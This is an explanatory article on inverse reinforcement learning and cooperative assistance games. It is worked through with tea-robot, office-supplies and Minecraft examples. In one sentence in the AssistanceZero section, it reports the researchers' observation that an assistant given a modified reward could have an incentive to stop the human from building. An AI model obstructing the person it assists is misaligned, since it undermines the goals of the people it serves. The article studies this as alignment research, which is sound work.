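# Expert demonstrations as a way to teach a reward: when they work and when they fail to convey preferences

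## What is a reward-learning agent, and how can someone teach it by example?

A reward-learning agent is a computer system that infers what a person wants from what the person does. Its designers collect evidence about the goal instead of writing it down in advance. The evidence is usually a demonstration, in which an expert does the task as well as possible while the system watches. Here, "demonstrator" means the person and "learner" means the system, which many papers call the robot.

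People teach by example because goals are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver has to balance following distance, speed, lane changes, and staying clear of the curb and pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could state the exact weight of each factor. Engineers in that position tend to adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, but showing somebody how to drive is much easier.

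Suppose a home robot has to carry tea from the kitchen to the sofa. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the rug are and whether the cup is full. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as moving to the next square of floor. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the demonstrator. A policy is judged by its total reward over the whole trip, so a good policy may accept a bad square now for better ones later. Reinforcement learning methods start with a reward function and use trial and error to find a policy that earns a high total reward.

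### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

The robot's owner carries a cup of tea to the sofa and walks around the rug. The robot could use this in two ways.

The learner could copy the expert's actions. *Behavioural cloning* treats each moment of the demonstration as a worked example, pairing the state with the demonstrator's action, and fits a policy to these pairs. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN, a driving system from the 1980s that learned to turn camera images into steering. Its neural network had only one hidden layer of five units, yet it drove across North America. But a small early error can put the learner in a state that the expert never visited, where it has no example to copy and is likely to err again.

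The robot could instead infer a reward that would make this walk sensible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner then plans its own policy to earn that reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two methods.

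If somebody moves the rug, a robot that copied the steps will still detour around the bare floor where the rug used to be, and may well cross the rug in its new place. A robot that inferred "squares with rug on them are bad" can plan a new route. Abbeel and Ng make the same point about traffic, which is different on every drive, and call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a case where a cloned policy can produce quite meaningless behaviour in a new environment.

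Experiments support this too. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a test in which experimenters learned a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot running forward, then disabled its two front legs. The old gait no longer worked and the robot could not move sideways, but a new policy trained on the old reward came close to expert scores in all five trials. Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with copying in a simulated 128-by-128 grid, and IRL approached the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations. The comparison somewhat favored IRL, because their algorithm could use an exact planner that knew how the grid worked, while the simplest copying method acted at random wherever it had not seen the expert.

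An inferred reward is also not certain to transfer to a new environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under the standard models of how people act on their rewards, an inferred reward is not guaranteed to pick out the right behaviour once actions have different effects, for example because the floor is slippery. A new starting position does not cause this problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that IRL usually needs a model of the environment, or access to it, and much more computation than learning actions directly. Osa and colleagues therefore recommend learning whichever gives the most compact description of the behaviour, which is often the reward for long-range planning and a direct mapping to actions for many other skills.

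### Rewards as weighted features

A learner cannot search through every conceivable reward function, so most of the classic work assumes a simple form:

R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of *features* of the state s, numbers that describe whatever might matter about it, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The designer supplies the features, and the learner has to find the weights, which encode the demonstrator's preferences.

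The tea example has two features. One equals 1 on every square the robot enters, since each step lets the tea cool. The other equals 1 only on rug squares. The direct route crosses four squares, three of them rug, and the detour crosses six squares and no rug. Summing the features along each route gives its *feature counts*, which are (4, 3) for the direct route and (6, 0) for the detour. A route's total reward is w times its counts. If each step earns −1 and each rug square earns an additional −1, the direct route earns −7 and the detour −6.

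When chance plays a part, or later rewards count for less than early ones, the learner uses the average discounted counts of a policy, which Abbeel and Ng call its feature expectations and write µ(π). The value of the policy is w·µ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good under *every* choice of weights w. Their algorithm therefore searches for a policy whose feature expectations nearly match the expert's. Such a policy performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if the learner never discovers that standard.

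So good imitation does not prove that the learner has the right reward, and in general many different rewards fit the same behaviour. The learned weights can still look sensible. Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of simulated driving in each of several styles. For the "nice" style, the learned weight on collisions was −0.077, and the right lane got a larger positive weight than the other lanes. For the "nasty" style, in which the driver hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234. They add that their theory gives no guarantee about any particular set of weights.

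### Updating on a demonstration

Real demonstrators make mistakes. If the learner assumed perfection, a single clumsy step could lead it badly astray. The standard remedy is the *noisily rational* model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better behaviour is exponentially more likely but worse behaviour still happens:

P(trajectory | w) ∝ exp(λ × total reward of the trajectory under w)

A trajectory is the whole path from start to finish. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the expression by its sum over all the trajectories the demonstrator could have taken gives a probability. The number λ sets how reliably the learner expects the demonstrator to choose well.

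Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted this kind of model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. (Their formula has no separate λ, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling λ.) They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. On trips held back from training, the model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, a modest improvement over the 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road.

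Another version applies the exponential rule to each action in turn, and it can give different probabilities. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. The rule for whole trajectories gives each route a probability of one third. The rule for single actions gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each.

The likelihood becomes a method of learning once the learner has some starting probabilities to update. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability for each possible reward. Suppose the robot considers just two:

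- *Careful*: a step costs 1 and a rug square costs 1 extra. The direct route earns −7, the detour −6.
- *Indifferent*: a step costs 1 and the rug does not matter. The direct route earns −4, the detour −6.

The robot initially assigns 50% probability to its owner being careful and 50% to indifferent. It sets λ to 1 and sees the owner take the detour. A careful owner would do this with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷) = 0.73, and an indifferent owner with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the owner is careful rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%, after one walk.

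The demonstration also changes what the robot should do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that will get no more evidence does best by acting on its average estimate of the weights. Before the demonstration, the average penalty for a rug square was 0.5, so the direct route scored −5.5 and was the better choice. Afterwards, the average is 0.86, the direct route scores about −6.6, and the robot goes around.

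Most experiments in this field score a learner by its *regret*, the reward it loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward. If the owner is careful but the robot concludes the owner is indifferent, it crosses the rug and gets −7 when it could have gotten −6, a regret of 1. If it makes the opposite mistake, it takes a needless detour, for a regret of 2. A wrong estimate that still leads to the right route causes no regret.

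The same detour means more or less depending on λ:

| λ | Chance of the detour if careful | Chance of the detour if indifferent | Robot's probability for "careful" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| infinity | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At λ = 0 the learner treats behaviour as random, so it learns nothing. At infinity it treats the demonstrator as perfect, which has two drawbacks even though it looks ideal in the table. First, one slip onto the rug would rule out "careful" for good, whereas at λ = 1 it would only lower the probability from 50% to 23%. Second, the learner cannot tell a mild dislike of the rug from a strong one. If a third candidate reward gave each rug square an extra penalty of 5, a perfect demonstrator would take the detour under both that reward and "careful". With some noise in the model, the detour has a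 different probability under each reward, so the learner can begin to separate them. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the demonstrator was trying to teach, regret was lowest at a middle value of λ.

### Serving a reward without adopting it

Even when the learner has found the right reward, giving the robot that reward as its own can be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a person whose morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee. A robot in the kitchen with that person can learn this desire by IRL, but it should get coffee *for the person* rather than want coffee for itself. The problem stays hidden in the driving simulator because the learner takes the driver's place there, and the driver's goals make sense for whoever is driving.

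Their solution is a two-player game they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), now usually called an *assistance game*. The human and the robot act in the same world, and each sees the state and the other's actions. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state, both their actions and a set of parameters θ (the weights w, in the linear case). Only the human knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and learning only improves its estimate of that reward.

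The players have a reason to teach and learn even though the payoff doesn't directly reward either, because a better-informed robot raises the payoff for both. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) keeps the common objective and unequal information. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes optimal play as a pair of strategies in which the human chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them with that purpose in mind. Computing such a pair exactly is generally still too slow for a robot to do while it works.

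### What the expert-demonstration assumption requires

Standard IRL leaves out the human half of that pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call its premise *demonstration by expert*. The demonstrator picks the actions that earn the most reward on the task, without considering how they affect the learner's beliefs. The coffee example shows why this premise is odd. Making a cup efficiently while the robot watches is an inefficient way to teach it to make coffee. A person who wanted to teach would explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is. An *instructive demonstration* is one the demonstrator chooses at least partly to inform the learner.

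The noisily rational model allows for mistakes, but it still assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. Suppose the owner of the tea robot walks around the rug twice to make her point clearer. The extra steps reduce the reward by the same amount whether she is careful or indifferent, so they are equally improbable under both rewards, and the robot's confidence stays at the 86% it reached after one lap.

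The word "expert" tends to blur three separate questions. The first is whether the demonstrator can perform well, which depends on skill and circumstance. The owner may trip, for example, or fail to notice the rug in the dark.

A demonstrator can perform a task perfectly without teaching the learner anything about their preferences. If the rug is moved to a corner, away from the direct route, careful and indifferent owners both walk straight to the sofa, so the robot's estimate of the chance that its owner is careful stays at 50%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a demonstrator can sometimes do better overall by giving up a little reward to make the demonstration clearer.

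A demonstrator may also have a reason to mislead the robot. An owner who mildly dislikes footprints on the rug, and who knows that the robot also learns from a careless housemate, might act as if she can't bear to step on the rug, so that the robot's average lands where she would like it. Her demonstration could be skillful and shift the robot's estimate a long way, but the estimate would still be wrong about her own preferences.

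## Is doing the task as well as possible the best way to teach it?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a demonstrator should sometimes do her part of a task slightly worse than she can, because the robot may then do its part much better. Their result applies to a demonstrator who is skilled, has no reason to mislead anyone, and will benefit from whatever the robot does afterwards.

The model is an assistance game with two phases. In the *learning phase*, the human acts and the robot learns about her preferences. In the *deployment phase*, the robot acts alone. Reward from both phases counts, so the value of a demonstration depends on the reward it produces directly and on what it leads the robot to do later. A demonstrator who fits the expert assumption considers only the direct reward.

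The robot's side of the problem is fairly easy. Once deployment starts, it should act on the mean of its beliefs about the human's preference, as the tea robot did. The reward is linear in that preference, so a plan's average reward under the robot's beliefs equals its reward at the average preference. If the human behaves like an expert, the robot should therefore run IRL on the demonstration and plan for the mean of the resulting beliefs.

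"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves in Theorem 3 that when a robot expects an expert demonstration from a human, her best response in some games is to do something else. She has a reason to do so because the robot will interpret her actions under that assumption.

### Paperclips and staples

The proof is an example about office supplies. The human's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples earn θp + (1 − θ)q. She can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. It initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

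An expert makes two staples if θ is below ½ and two paperclips if it is above ½. One of each is always worth exactly 1, and two of her favourite item are worth more than that unless θ is exactly ½. A robot that expects an expert will respond as follows:

- If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and ½, with a mean of ¼. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples.
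- If it sees two paperclips, the mean is ¾ and it makes 90 paperclips.
- If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly ½. Ninety of either item would be worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

The human can predict all this and compare the totals:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

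Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92. So she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns 1 and the robot adds 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each lowers the reward from her own work by 0.02 but raises the reward from the robot's work by 4.1.

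After the expert demonstration, the robot believes that θ is below ½. This is true but too vague to be useful, because it doesn't distinguish her from people who have no use for paperclips at all. The instructive demonstration leads the robot to believe that θ is exactly ½, which is false but close enough for it to produce the right batch.

The robot's responses would still be best once it takes her policy into account. Two staples would then imply that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and one of each would still imply a mean of ½. So neither player can gain by changing policy while the other's stays the same.

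### How much teaching is worth

A human with θ = 0.49 gains about 9% by teaching. Most people in this game would gain nothing. The rules are enough to work out the averages over all values of θ (arithmetic):

| What the human does | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 69.00 |
| Instructive demonstration | 69.27 |
| Expert work, and she also tells the robot θ | 69.28 |

For 89% of preferences, the expert demonstration is also the best one for teaching. For the other 11%, a demonstration chosen to teach gains 2.5 on average, and just under 5 for someone who is almost indifferent. Overall, choosing demonstrations to teach recovers nearly everything that perfect knowledge of the preferences could add, but that is only 0.4% of the total.

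These numbers depend heavily on the details of the game. If the robot could make 60 of each instead of 50, the same calculation would give an average gain of about 2.4, or 3.5%. Theorem 3 does not quantify the gain.

The stakes also matter. Multiply the robot's output by k, so that k = 10 means it repeats its batch ten times. Two staples then lead to a total of (2 + 90k)(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 1 + 50k. The lower threshold for teaching becomes (1 + 40k)/(2 + 90k), and the upper one is its mirror image around ½ (arithmetic):

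| k | Values of θ for which she should make one of each | Share of all preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | only ½, where all her options tie | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.483 to 0.517 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.455 to 0.545 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.446 to 0.554 | 10.9% |
| without limit | 0.444 to 0.556 | 11.1% |

At k = 0 the robot's work is worth nothing, so teaching it is pointless. The interval then widens quickly but stays within 4/9 to 5/9. Outside that range, even a robot that knew θ would make 90 of a single item, so she has no reason to steer it towards a mixture. Past k = 1, higher stakes barely change who should teach and mostly increase the loss from not teaching, which is about 4.1 per batch at θ = 0.49.

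Expert demonstration is optimal whenever no other demonstration would improve the robot's later work by more than it loses on the current task. This is true when the later work is unimportant. It can also be true when the stakes are enormous, if the robot can learn everything it needs for its own choice from the expert's behaviour. Suppose the robot could only make 90 staples or 90 paperclips. It would only need to know which item the expert prefers, and it could learn this from an expert demonstration. The robot would still know very little about θ, but knowing more would not change its choice.

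### A larger test in simulation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a navigation task. The demonstrator was a program, so the experiment tested what a good teacher could achieve, not what people do. The program steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time. The robot then started again from a random square and steered itself. The features measured how close a square was to each of several landmarks, and each feature had a weight between −1 and 1 that was available only to the demonstrator.

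The robot learns by maximum-entropy IRL, the method of Ziebart and colleagues. It looks for weights under which a noisily rational person would produce, on average, the feature counts it has just seen. A demonstrator who knows this can work backwards. She calculates the feature counts that the robot would expect from somebody with her true weights, and looks for a route with similar counts. The *instructive rule* picks the trajectory τ with the highest value of

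θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward of the route, where θ is now the list of weights and φ(τ) is the list of feature counts. In the second term, φ_θ is the list of counts the robot would expect, and the double bars denote the distance between φ_θ and φ(τ). The number η sets how much reward she will give up to be clearer. At η = 0 the rule gives an expert demonstration. Ideally the penalty would be the robot's eventual regret, but that takes a lot of computation, so the rule uses the distance instead.

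One of the maps has two good areas, one slightly better than the other. The expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns little except where the reward is highest. The instructive route visits both areas, so the robot infers a reward map much more like the real one. Knowing about the second area is useful because a robot that starts from a random square may be much closer to it.

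The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. It measured the robot's regret, the distance between its predicted behaviour and the behaviour predicted from the true weights, and the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Instructive demonstration did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001). The measures were only weakly related, which makes their agreement more convincing. The advantage on the two measures other than regret was larger with 3 features than with 10, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this to mean that a reward with fewer features is easier to teach.

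The result is less general than it appears from those numbers. The scores don't subtract the reward the demonstrator gives up, so they show that the robot learned more but not that the pair earned more overall. The instructive rule also relies on the demonstrator knowing which algorithm the robot runs.

In a follow-up to this experiment, regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. (λ is a parameter of the robot's model of the human, whereas η is a parameter of the demonstrator.) A robot that expects some mistakes is therefore easier to teach, even when the teacher makes none. At either extreme of λ, many different sets of weights predict the same feature counts, so the teacher can't find a route that singles out her weights.

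### The demonstrator has to predict the learner

Theorem 3 is an existence result, so a single example is enough to prove it, but it doesn't show how often real tasks are like that example. It also assumes that the human knows exactly how the robot will interpret each action, which is a strong assumption for a person with a new robot.

The human can end up worse off by teaching if she mispredicts how the robot will respond. Suppose the robot initially considers only values of θ between 0 and 0.8, all equally likely, and the human's true θ is 0.53. If the robot responds as before, she earns 51 by making one of each and 48.76 by making two paperclips, so she should teach by making one of each. But an expert almost never makes one of each, so a robot might reasonably dismiss it as a mistake. It would then keep its initial mean of 0.4 and make 90 staples, leaving her with 43.3. Compared with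 making two paperclips, teaching earns her 2.24 more if the robot responds as before and 5.46 less if it dismisses the demonstration, so she should teach only if she is at least 71% sure that it will respond as before (arithmetic).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method for computing the best pair of policies works as if one planner could program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the results might help to train people as teachers. They leave for future work the question of how two independent players could come to have the right expectations of each other. They predict that experienced users will start to teach. In the experiments of *Showing versus Doing* (2016), human teachers changed their demonstrations roughly as a model of teaching predicts.

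The LessWrong post *General cooperative inverse RL convergence* offers a theorem for a robot that uses Thompson sampling, meaning it draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Under the theorem's assumptions, the human and the robot approach a pair of policies in which neither could gain much by changing alone. But one assumption is that the human has enough time to inform the robot and that both can then improve their policies, which is a large part of what one would want to prove. The post calls the form of this assumption "somewhat cheating". The resulting equilibrium also need not be the best one available.

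Teaching is least risky when it doesn't make the human do the task any worse, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies this case. In its example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

An expert who wants A has to place her block at the side. An expert who wants B doesn't care where it goes, so the robot expects her to choose the side half of the time. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 25% and sees her place the block at the side. Its probability for A rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × ½), or 40%. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot rules out A. A person who wants A therefore cannot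 get it, however perfect the robot believes her to be. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

The solution is a convention in which a person who wants B always places her block on top, which is just as good for her, so that a block at the side means A. The robot has to expect this, so it must be a *pragmatic learner*, which assumes that the demonstrator is choosing her actions to teach it, whereas a *literal learner* assumes that she is simply doing the task. Every action is still an expert action, and she teaches only by how she chooses between equally good ones.

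*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that one round of reasoning is enough for an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. The method starts with an expert human and a robot that interprets the human's actions literally. It then works out how a human would teach that robot, and how a robot should interpret that teacher. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions.

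The proof requires the human to think that the literal robot sometimes errs. If the robot never erred and already favoured B, a person who wants B would get it either way and would have no reason to prefer the top. The method also does not yet cover actions that are best for several goals at once, and it has been tested only on the block-building task.

### Solving the whole game

The best pair of policies is harder to find in most assistance games, and this was a serious obstacle from the start. Known methods for cooperative games with private information can take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. They reduced the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single planner who cannot observe part of the state. The robot's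 beliefs about θ then contain everything it needs to know about the past.

The planner has to choose a complete rule for the human, stating what she would do under every possible preference. Even with 4 actions and 10 preferences, there are about a million such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid listing them. The planner works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it has already computed how the robot will respond to each human action. Because the human knows her own preference, the planner can then calculate her best action directly. This removes the exponential factor and still gives an optimal answer. In the paper's tests, it made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster.

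Their version also drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. It only needs a model of how her choices depend on the value of each action, where that value includes the robot's planned response. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) had already proposed a solution that uses cognitive science models of human decision making.

In an example from Malik and colleagues, a human and a robot prepare a meal together, but only the human knows whether it should be a sandwich or tomato soup. A sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, and soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Choosing tomatoes therefore clearly signals soup, while a first portion of bread fits both recipes unless the robot expects her to be teaching. In the larger games their method could solve, the human sometimes took actions that were clearly worse for the task but better as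 signals, and the robot used them to earn her a higher reward. The behaviour in Theorem 3 therefore also occurs outside the office-supplies example, although these humans were simulated too.

The learner can also help make demonstrations more informative. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the robot commits to a policy and the human responds to it. In the maze example, the robot decides which doors to unlock and the human walks to a target that only she knows. By changing the layout between episodes, the robot can learn more from her ordinary behaviour. She doesn't have to teach or guess how the robot interprets her, but she must know what it will do. In experiments on mazes and randomly generated problems, this approach estimated the reward much better than standard IRL did.

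*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies games in which the human and the assistant meet repeatedly and must learn a shared code as they play. Over many rounds, its algorithms achieve an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. So that they can coordinate, the human rarely changes her policy, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does.

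This is the first guarantee of its kind, but it is not a recommendation to replace expert demonstration. In the office-supplies game, expert demonstration earns, by calculation, 99.6% of what instructive demonstration does. The 63% is a lower bound that covers even the worst games. The model also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after each round, which an IRL learner does not, and that the human follows a specific algorithm, which a real person might not do.

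### Assistance with a very large number of goals

Until recently, experiments on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees a blueprint of the house. Both the human and the assistant can place and break blocks, and the pair gains 1 point for each correct change and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

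Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant built essentially none of the house. It had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, and the reward was a very noisy signal for both. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, with some further help in training, raised its share of the house to about 7%. But they point out that with this reward the task is no longer an assistance game, and that the assistant could have a reason to stop the human from building.

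AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to plan. With the same simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the human took 158 actions, down from about 200.

The robot still needs a realistic model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models trained only to maximise reward, including one that approximates noisy rationality, predicted real players badly and built much faster than those players did. Models that copied recorded players predicted them well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with models that combined copying and planning.

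They also compared AssistanceZero with another kind of expert demonstration, in which an experienced player shows how to *assist*. They trained a network on 10,000 simulated building episodes, then tuned it to imitate the experienced player. A simulated human needed about 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitator's help and 179 with AssistanceZero's. Real participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. Participants were especially impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other wrong ones.

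The comparison put the imitator at a disadvantage, because its examples of good assistance came from only half of 18 recorded episodes, while AssistanceZero could get unlimited practice with a simulated human. AssistanceZero also solves only the robot's half of the game, since the simulated human follows a fixed policy and does not plan her actions around what the assistant believes. The experiment therefore shows how much a robot can gain by interpreting people well, but gives little evidence about how much people could add by teaching it.

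People's goals also often lack the fixed format of a blueprint. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops the fixed list of goals. A language model proposes possible goals as a conversation goes on, removes those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest by how likely they are. The assistant then acts on the goals that seem likely enough.

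## What do perfect demonstrations leave undetermined?

If the demonstrator never makes a mistake and the robot can watch her as often as it likes, the robot will eventually know exactly what she does, but many different rewards would still explain her behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call this problem *degeneracy* and work out the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal.

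For the tea robot, the set of rewards that fit is easy to find. The detour has feature counts (6, 0) and the direct route has (4, 3). If w₁ is the weight on each step and w₂ is the extra weight on a rug square, the detour is at least as good whenever 6w₁ ≥ 4w₁ + 3w₂, or 2w₁ ≥ 3w₂. If each step has a penalty of 1, every rug penalty of ⅔ or more fits. The weights (1, 0) also fit, and they describe an owner who doesn't mind the robot crossing the rug but prefers it to take more steps. Brown and Niekum (2019) explain in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each demonstrated choice adds inequalities like this one, and the rewards that fit are those that satisfy all of them.

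The weights (0, 0) satisfy every such inequality. If the reward is the same whatever happens, the detour is as good as any other route, so no demonstration can rule out a constant reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require an algorithm to recover only rewards that are not constant. An indifferent person may act just like someone with strong preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would judge the second person indifferent too.

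Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed policy most clearly from its alternatives. With a step cost of 1 and a rug penalty of r, the detour scores 3r − 2 more than crossing the rug. The rule therefore favours the largest penalty the designer allows, unless the designer also penalises large rewards. But nothing the robot has seen suggests that its owner cares that much about the rug.

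### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best. If the careful owner's step and rug penalties both double from 1 to 2, the routes earn −14 and −12 instead of −7 and −6, and she still takes the detour. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. The units matter only if the robot has to weigh her wishes against something else, such as another person's wishes.

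Adding the same amount to every state is also harmless if the demonstrator goes on acting forever. In Amin and Singh's example, a reward of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states is equivalent to (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). But the addition can change which route is best if a longer route collects the extra amount more often. The indifferent owner earns −4 on the direct route and −6 on the detour. Adding 2 to every step changes these totals to 4 and 6, so she should now prefer the detour.

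A third change is harder to spot. It applies when the reward can depend on the move from one state to the next, and it uses the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action and s′ is the next state. This is *potential-based shaping*. On a trip from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the added terms come to

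[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The two copies of γΦ(s₁) cancel. On a longer trip, every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way. If the potential is 0 where trips end, the total discounted reward of every trip from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

Suppose the owner can reach the sofa through the hall or through the dining room. Let γ be 0.9, and set the potential to 2 in the kitchen, 10 in the hall and 0 in the other two places:

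| Route | Added on the first step | Added on the second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2 |
| Through the dining room | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 | −2 |

A robot could therefore infer that its owner loves entering the hall and hates leaving it, and no perfect demonstration in this house would prove it wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

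### Choices the expert never makes

An expert who avoids a place tells the learner little about it. Suppose a careful owner never enters the storeroom off her kitchen because her usual detour has a total reward of −6. Any reward function that gives a trip through the storeroom a total below −6 fits her behavior. The vase inside could be worth 7 to her, or 7,000. The robot can't even conclude that the storeroom is a bad place to be, because it could contain something worth 1,000 if opening the door had a reward of −1,100. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, rewards in states an optimal expert never visits can take any value, as long as the rewards for the moves leading there are low enough that going there never becomes attractive.

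Brown and Niekum give an example with six cells, one of them grey. Their expert's route shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. The learner could settle this by watching the expert start from the top right corner, because from there she would go around the grey cell.

Demonstrations may also fail to show how much an expert values a state, because the expert never has to give up anything to reach it. In a grid from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. A second square, y, may be worth less to the agent than x, or nothing at all. Because the agent can always reach x, the learner never finds out how much y is worth relative to x. Amin and Singh then add walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in their experiments, y must be worth at least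 21% as much as x (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21).

The same thing happens in a single choice. One person values tea, coffee and water at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and her neighbour values them at 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Both always choose tea, so a thousand perfect demonstrations from each would look identical. The learner can infer that both like tea best, but not what to bring each of them when the tea runs out. If it guesses wrong, it brings a drink worth 0 instead of one worth 0.4.

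### What occasional mistakes can reveal

For a single choice between options A and B, the exponential rule for a noisily rational demonstrator gives

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = λ × (value of A − value of B)

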